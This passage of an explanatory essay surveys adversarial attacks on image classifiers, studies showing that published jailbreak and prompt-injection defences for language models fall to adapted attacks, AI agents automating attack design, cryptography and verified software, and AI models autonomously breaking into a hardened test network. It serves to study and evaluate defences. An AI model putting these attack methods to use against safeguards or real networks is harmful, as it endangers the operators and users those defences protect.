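An image classifier computes a score for every label it knows, such as "cat" or "lorry", and outputs the label with the highest score. During training, a computer adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. An attacker can turn this procedure around by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the image so that the loss goes up:

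maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) over *δ*, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is the change, with one number *δ*ᵢ for each colour value in the image. The limit *ε* keeps the change too small to notice. A common choice is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the classifier mislabels the altered image, that image is an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two groups who independently found the weakness in 2013, one of which named adversarial examples.

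Even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. The attacker therefore uses the gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, which shows for every colour value at once whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. He takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

*x*(*t*+1) = clip(*x*(*t*) + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*(*t*), *y*)))

The step size is *α*, and "clip" brings any colour value that has moved more than *ε* from the original back within that limit. A few hundred steps are usually enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier's accuracy drops from about 95% to about zero.

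### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on denying the attacker a usable gradient. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues used better attacks to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partially.

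One of the six, thermometer encoding, converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros before the classifier sees it. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value doesn't change the row until it passes 0.7, when the seventh digit becomes a one. Because the encoding changes only at these thresholds, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker cannot use it to decide whether to raise or lower a value.

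The defence's developers knew that the standard attack would not work on the encoded images, so they designed another for those images. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 50%. When they also trained the classifier on the altered images that this attack produced, accuracy under attack rose to 80%, far above the roughly 50% that the best existing method achieved. However, images designed to fool a different classifier cut the accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so the developers' attack must have been missing altered images that would have fooled the classifier.

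Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding's step function when they ran an image through the classifier, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the version that was also trained against attacks. That second classifier did worse than one trained the same way without the encoding, because it had been trained against a weak attack.

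Other defences hid the gradient by different means. One resized and padded each image at random, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero. PixelDefend cleaned up each image in a long series of computations that made the gradient hard to calculate. Its developers had also considered the stronger attack and assumed that nobody could carry it out, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

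The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its developers had reported. The better of the two classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas, so the result does not estimate how defences fare in general, but they reported on every defence they chose. The developers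 of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The attacks needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. Others had stopped their attacks too early. The defence k-winners-take-all makes the loss jump about so wildly that the gradient at any one point is meaningless. Its developers ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

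Another defence looked for two peculiarities of adversarial examples. Some make the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, while others are so close to the border between two labels that a little random noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which has neither peculiarity. After they refined the attack once, the detector caught none of the altered images. The armed groups used much the same method when they sent people who did not fit a profile.

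One defence used random numbers in its calculations and misclassified even an unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting the same image until it was misclassified. At a 5% error rate, 50 submissions give a 92% chance of at least one error. Using more random samples per image would fix this, but would make the classifier slower and more expensive to run.

### Defences for language models

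In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against these attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack with little computing power.

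Gradients are less useful against language models, because text changes in whole words and a small change of wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues relied mostly on two other methods. In the first, a language model proposed attacks, and a program varied and recombined the most successful ones. In the second, they trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when one worked. They chose whichever method seemed best suited to each defence.

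| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
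| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also used a hidden check. The attacker tried to make the model do a different task from the one it had been given, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. The rates are not comparable with one another because each defence had its own test, but the contrast with the fixed attacks is large. MetaSecAlign, for example, had stopped all but 2% of the fixed attacks.

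The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different, secret request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since those must have come from the planted text. A persistent attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret would therefore have protected MELON's users from only a small share of these attacks.

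Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the contestants succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A case counted as a success if at least one contestant got through, so the result reflects the group's combined efforts and is little guide to a single attacker's chances.

Some newer results are better for the defenders. In *AgentDyn* (2026), hand-made adaptive attacks on three commercial models from 2025 succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to weak attacks, which is the right caution given earlier failures. *AgentShield* (2026) sets traps for hijacked agents by offering them fake tools. In 1,728 runs of attacks designed to avoid the traps, none succeeded on commercial models and seven did on open ones. However, these results come from the developers'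 own tests, as did most of the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A program could already find the adversarial examples once someone had written it. The same year, other researchers combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and found that developers had often overstated a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But for an adaptive attack, someone still had to read about the new defence, find its weak point and design the attack to suit it.

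Few people carried out adaptive attacks well. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of the main studies described so far, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two. A defence that only a few specialists can break may be safe enough in practice, as long as their skill remains rare.

Both men also helped test whether AI could replace that skill. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description of a defence and its code, and asked for adversarial examples that would beat it. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences, got 51 implementations running, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent that did best on the course exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises.

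Attacks on some of the real defences had already been published, and a model might have seen them in training. That probably did not inflate the results much, because giving the model the published attack hardly improved its success rate. The 21% success rate is low, but it shows that AI can automate some adaptive attacks. The tests used models available in early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

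*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design attack algorithms. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 attacks from earlier research and their results. It proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to design the next one, repeating this about a hundred times. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of test questions, compared with 48% for the best earlier one. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one after automatic tuning. The agent had developed that new algorithm on other models and for a different task.

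Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing attacks, with few new ideas. An agent that started with only one earlier attack did much worse, even though it could search the internet. The algorithms also need full access to the target model's weights, which attackers do not have for most commercial models.

Some automated attacks avoid that limitation. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts prompt injections to a defence, using a small number of queries to a language model. Of the ten defences tested, five had kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero, and AutoDojo got past four of those five. The results depend on the model under attack. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defence, tested AutoDojo on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than the original attacks. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies a similar automated search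 to AI agents already in commercial use.

### What held up better

The fifth defence in that test, Progent, limits which tools an agent may use and for what. AutoDojo found that defences of this kind, which restrict the system around the model, gave some real protection. Even if the model tries to follow the planted text, the restrictions may stop it from doing what the attacker wants.

For image classifiers, adversarial training has lasted longest. It chooses the weights *θ* to solve

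minimise over *θ* the average of [ maximum over |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. The attack is repeated as the weights change, so the classifier trains on attacks adapted to its current weights, although the classifier is fixed once training ends. The language-model defences that were trained on known attacks did not adapt the attacks during training, or did so only weakly, and Nasr and colleagues think this is why they failed.

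*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best current model of this type classifies 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. The figure in 2018 was 47%. Because AutoAttack is the same for every model, an attack tailored to this one might lower the score. The model uses a technique called MeanSparse. In *MeanSparse* (2024), the technique's developers tested it on a small network against an adaptive attack. This attack was stronger than the standard one, but the technique still helped.

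Even at 75%, the attacker succeeds one time in four, and the defence makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. The model is right on 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 classes, Bunzel puts the average defended model at 73% on unaltered images and 47% under attack, even though the attacker may change each colour value only half as much. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others.

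No test of adversarial training can rule out a better attack, because the computer only approximates the maximum in the formula. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the output. One way is to build the classifier so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, called the Lipschitz constant (not the loss, which has the same symbol). The guaranteed radius is then

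*r* = (highest score − second-highest score) / (*L*√2)

If "cat" scores 2.4, "dog" scores 1.0 and *L* is 1, then *r* is (2.4 − 1.0) / √2, or about 1. The formula includes √2 because a change in the image can lower one score while raising the other. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent scores for this method. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and the guarantee covers the whole stated radius.

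| Images | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 81.7% is not directly comparable with the 75.28% for adversarial training, because it allows the attacker much smaller changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74 by this measure, about twelve times the smallest radius in the table. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that when the two methods are compared on equal terms, certified models are still less accurate and do worse in practice against known attacks. Adversarially trained models may be safer than anyone can prove, because checking them takes impractically long.

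The first premise of the pessimistic argument is false within a certificate's stated radius, because the attacker has no unprotected point to find. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes to the image, such as a burglar wearing a large hat. It also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will not change, so a classifier that is wrong about an image stays wrong. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that anyone has certified at comparable radii.

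### How far the results apply to banks and airports

The researchers faced almost none of the obstacles that make crime difficult. The attack on k-winners-take-all used two million gradient calculations for a single image. According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard attack on language models makes 256,000 queries to perfect one short piece of text. The researchers did not risk arrest or closed accounts when an attempt failed, so *q* in the retry formula, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, was zero. By contrast, a hijacker who sets off the metal detector may get no second attempt, and a bank can block a card after a few wrong PINs.

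The researchers also learned much more from each failed attack than the IRA did. They could usually see how close an attempt had come to succeeding, and sometimes the exact confidence of the filter that had stopped it. When the IRA's bombs stopped going off, the group could not tell whether jamming was the cause.

The ability to retry without penalty also weakens the usual advice to combine several defences. Suppose two independent filters each stop 90% of attempts. Together they let through one attempt in 100. Those odds are only a minor obstacle for a program that can keep trying all night, though they would be a serious one for a thief who risks arrest each time. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, because the attacker could adapt to all of them at once.

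None of these studies measured how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. That is a sensible standard for a defence presented as secure. They tested the pessimistic argument's claim that an attacker can find the gaps, but assumed its claim that searching takes little effort.

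The defences also did not change during these experiments. Their code was already published, and the defenders could not study failed attempts and repair the weakness before the next one. A bank's fraud department can do both if it notices the attempts.

The comparison works best when an attacker can get his own copy of the defence. A burglar can buy the same lock his target uses and practise on it at home, and anyone can download an open-weight model or filter and test attacks on it in private. Either attacker then needs to face the real target only once. An imperfect copy is much less useful. Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial examples made on one network usually fool another less than half the time, even with the best methods. A bank therefore gains some protection by keeping its fraud model on its own servers, though the 76% success rate against MELON shows that an attacker who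 can query a system freely may not need a copy.

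## Fixed defences that hold: cryptography and verified software

Banks, web browsers and messaging apps depend on encryption, which is a fixed defence. A cipher always does the same calculation, its design is public, and an attacker can work on his own copy for years without anyone noticing. Most of the machine-learning defences that researchers attacked under such conditions failed, but several widely used ciphers have held up for more than twenty years, partly because their designers assumed that attackers would know everything except the key.

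### How cryptographers define security

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Cryptographers define its security by a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the private key. The usual standard is security against an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack:

1. The referee generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker also knows exactly how the encryption works.
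2. The attacker sends the referee any encrypted messages (ciphertexts) he likes, and the referee decrypts them. He can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.
3. He writes two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands back the result.
4. He may go on asking for decryptions of anything except that one ciphertext.
5. He guesses which of his two messages it contains.

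A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures how far he departs from that:

Adv(*A*) = | 2 · Pr[*A* guesses correctly] − 1 |

The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses by tossing a coin, 0.01 for one who is right 50.5% of the time, and 1 for one who is always right. A scheme meets the standard if every attacker limited to a stated amount of computation has an advantage below some tiny number.

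Real systems have accidentally given attackers the kind of information these rules allow, so the rules are less generous than they may look. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use a web server's error messages in place of the referee's answers. The errors revealed only whether a decrypted message had the right format, but about a million carefully chosen queries were enough to decrypt a recorded message.

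No one can test every possible attacker. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that, for many public-key schemes, cryptographers can instead prove that an efficient attack would give them an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem. The proof shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves the problem, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the scheme is secure only if the problem is hard, which nobody has proved. Confidence that it is hard comes mostly from years of failed attempts to solve it efficiently.

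Cryptography can hold by a very wide margin. An attacker who checks 10¹⁸ possible values of a 128-bit secret key every second for a year gets through about 3 × 10²⁵ of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so his chance of finding the right one is roughly one in 11 trillion. In the retry formula, *q* is zero because nobody will catch him and *n* is huge, but *p* is so small that he still almost certainly fails. Adding one bit to the key doubles his work and adds almost none for the defender.

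### Proofs about software

A sound cipher is little use if the program that runs it has a bug. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts how, in 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library, let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. OpenSSL sent back as much data as the requester claimed to have sent, without checking the claim.

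Testing easily misses such errors. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them a second would take 585 years. Formal verification uses a proof instead. Someone writes the desired property as a mathematical statement, such as that the program never reads outside the memory set aside for a request, whatever the request contains. A proof then shows that the code satisfies the statement, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step.

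Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this makes proof-writing an ideal job for language models. If a model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of being accepted. However, it cannot check whether the statement proved is the one people needed.

Verifying software by hand is very slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a 2005 compiler for the C programming language, among the first big successes. Another is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of C per person per working day.

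In October 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Even at a tenth of the labour seL4 took, verifying 123 libraries would have taken about 246 person-years.

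The seL4 proof established that the code behaves as its full specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs cover narrower properties. Some of them show that a test program built from a library for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An attacker can tell from the size limit where the guarantee stops, as with the radius of a certified classifier. These proofs do not cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or applications that use the library differently from the test program. They also do not rule out the library returning a wrong answer without crashing.

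### Ways round the mathematics

In the cryptographers' game, the referee returns only answers. A real device also takes time and uses electricity, and both can reveal secrets. Suppose a lock checks a four-digit code from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. An attacker who times the response can find the digits one by one, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing could reveal private keys in much the same way. Such leaks are called side channels. Programmers can close the timing channel by making every calculation take the same time, but first someone has to realise that an attacker can time the device.

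Attackers can also steal keys or deceive the people who hold them. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. Soghoian notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, described hacking, the bulk collection of unencrypted communications and backdoors in hardware and standards, but contained very little about codebreaking. This suggests that the agency mostly bypassed encryption instead of breaking it, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because codebreaking successes are among the agency's best-guarded secrets.

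Payment cards are a clearer case, because thieves bypassed the chip without breaking its cryptography. A cipher can make the pessimistic argument's first premise false for one route of attack, but the premise can still be true for the bank as a whole.

### False assumptions

RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, starts from two secret prime numbers that the user's software should choose at random. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can factor it back into the two primes can work out the private key. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) describes a search by Ryan and Hanno Böck for keys whose bits were mostly zeros. They recovered 603 private keys and traced one common pattern to a programming error in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program.

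A small decimal example shows why the zeros matter. The primes 1009 and 1013 multiply to 1,022,117. Split into blocks of three digits, the product gives 1, 22 and 117, which are the coefficients of *x*² + 22*x* + 117. This factors into (*x* + 9)(*x* + 13), and setting *x* to 1000 gives back both primes. Computers can factor polynomials easily even when they cannot factor an ordinary number of the same length, so longer keys with the same pattern would have been no safer.

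The mathematical problem may also be easier to solve than people thought. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, but they do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards institute NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers and which rest on different mathematics.

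Neither the government nor the two companies named the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve and the long RSA keys that Valsorda takes as a clue. Soghoian adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers may call a scheme broken even when an attack would take too much computing power to carry out.

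Defenders cannot fully repair this kind of failure afterwards. In a press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A new cipher protects only the messages encrypted with it, so copies already collected keep their old encryption.

Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum attack on the lattice problems behind two of the replacement standards. CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest standard keys. Older attacks take far fewer operations but are still infeasible. The group expects the new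 attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will ever become practical.

### Key lengths that age

A fixed key length becomes less secure as computing gets cheaper and software improves. Researchers track this decline for RSA by factoring published challenge numbers, and from 2020 the record was 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026, 16 days apart. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with Devin, the company's AI coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

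Early accounts differed on whether Lu had used AI. Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used none, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin itself. Anyone can check the factorisation by division, so the result is not in doubt. Weis (2026) likewise published both of his factors in *RSA-896*, and credits Claude.

Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the cost of Weis's run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 graphics chips working without a break. Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to those chips, so the record did not depend on new mathematics. The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

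exp(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

for a number *N*. Applied to Weis's run, the formula gives these rough costs:

| Key length | Work relative to 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

*Is RSA broken?* (2026) arrives at the same ratio for 2,048 bits. The formula ignores memory and other practical limits, but the last two rows differ by far too much for that to matter. An organisation with 10,000 of these chips could break a 1,024-bit key in about a month. Weis warned that many owners of large GPU fleets could now attack such keys. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made these attacks cheaper still (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

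This kind of ageing gives plenty of warning. SciTechDaily's coverage of the 829-bit record quoted the computer scientist Nadia Heninger as saying that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes. The recommended minimum was already 2,048 bits. Anyone still using 1,024-bit keys in 2026 had years to change, though equipment installed decades ago may be difficult to update.

### When to trust a fixed defence

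A fixed defence deserves trust if its designers have specified everything an attacker can send, observe and touch, and if it withstands an attacker with all those abilities by a wide margin. Timing attacks worked because designers had not considered that an attacker could measure how long operations took. The short-sleeve keys failed because the software did not choose primes in the way the design assumed.

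The security margin should be wide enough to hold even if the forecast behind it is badly wrong. If factoring took a million times less computation, breaking a 2,048-bit key would still take about a million GPU-years, while a 1,024-bit key could be broken in a few hours on a single chip. But a margin calculated from known attacks doesn't protect against a new mathematical idea, which may eliminate it in one step. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker needs a breakthrough against each, and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly. A cipher can stay unchanged for decades, but someone has to keep checking that it is still secure.

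The parts of society that come closest to meeting both conditions are those an attacker can enter only through a narrow digital channel. Examples are encrypted messages, the signatures on software updates, the codes that authorise card payments and the small programs that open files from strangers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt them. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, one codebase of that size would need about 4.6 million lines of proof, which only AI could plausibly write. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security in general may stop depending on the race to patch flaws. Galois works in formal verification and so has an interest in that view, and its argument applies only to flaws that someone can state as a property of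 the code.

Airports, schools and streets cannot be secured the way cryptography and verified software can, because nobody can list everything a person might do there. Even a locked cockpit door depends on the crew keeping it shut. Most organisations have some parts that can be secured this way and others that cannot. A hospital could encrypt its records and use a verified program to open the scans it receives, but a caller might still persuade a receptionist to reset a doctor's password.

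## AI models against a hardened test network, 2026

A company network usually contains some strong cryptography and many ordinary programs, settings and user accounts that nobody has proved secure. Administrators harden these by closing what nobody needs, restricting who can log in where and encrypting internal traffic. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well a network hardened this way would withstand attacks by an AI model working alone.

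AISI used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI says experts build its ranges from connected machines, services and weaknesses, which the attacker must get through one after another. This is harder than solving separate hacking puzzles because the attacker must work out what each success makes possible and keep going for hours.

### The Last Ones

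AISI's first corporate range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

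These successes were weak evidence about well-protected networks. AISI had built the weaknesses into the range for the models to find, and the range had no defensive software, nobody monitoring it and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed its design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a model could find a way into a network where nobody had deliberately planted one.

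Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and software that monitors the machines for malicious activity. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. AISI told it to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research system and gave it no further help.

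AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

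Besides running existing hacking tools, the two successful models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

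Hardening stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in the same year, so it can still keep out attackers who have only older or weaker models. Zero Energy had no "window of effectiveness" (RAND's term) against the two newer models, because both got in the first time AISI used the range.

### The unintended starting position and other caveats

The most serious flaw in the test was that its builders misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting computer. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal protections, but the result provides little evidence about the outer layer and doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded if the router had worked as intended.

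The same mistake supports the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that a fixed measure leaves some points unprotected. Specialists worked for months on a small network, had the design reviewed, and still left an unintended opening. Administrators of larger and older networks are unlikely to do better.

All 23 successes were on one network, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is enough to be fairly confident that it would succeed there at least 75% of the time. This is much weaker evidence about other hardened networks, because repeated runs on one network cannot show how common its flaws are elsewhere.

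The test network lacked some protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows features, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because they did not work well in a simulation. The machines also lacked updates from September onwards, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that kept those features on and installed every update promptly would have been harder to attack, though it is unclear by how much.

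Zero Energy also differed from real networks in that it was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment. Zorz quotes AISI's view that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Cloud security tools might have made the attack harder, while forgotten servers and employees who fall for fraudulent emails would have made it easier.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict what customers can do with the models. These safeguards affect who could carry out such an attack today, but switching them off does not change what the test showed about the network. They offer less protection once people can download comparable models and run them on their own computers. The NCSC expects that to happen in 2027, since downloadable models have recently trailed the best ones by four to six months. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether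 downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

Most of the caveats so far suggest that the result overstates the danger to a well-run company. AISI also had reasons to think the models could do better, for example with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human to guide them, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability on this range, but they might do worse against a company whose staff fight back.

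### Hardening without response

The range tested static hardening almost exclusively. Zero Energy had no security team, and no person or AI investigated alerts. The protective software on each machine could act by itself, but nobody would rewrite its rules, change a password or disconnect a machine in response to an attack. The network was also the same at the start of every run, so any weakness one attacker used was still there for the next.

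The test provides good evidence for the first two premises of the pessimistic argument, because the network had gaps and a capable attacker found them. It provides only partial evidence for the third premise, that an attacker loses little by moving to another target or trying again. The models had a single target, so the test cannot show displacement. At $168, the search was cheap, but intruders often worry most about being discovered, and discovery had no consequences here.

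How much that risk would matter depends on how long an attack takes. Suppose that in every hour there is a chance *c* that defenders notice the intruder and throw him out. His chance of lasting *h* hours is (1 − *c*)^*h*. For GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and the two models' median runs, this gives:

| Chance of expulsion per hour | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
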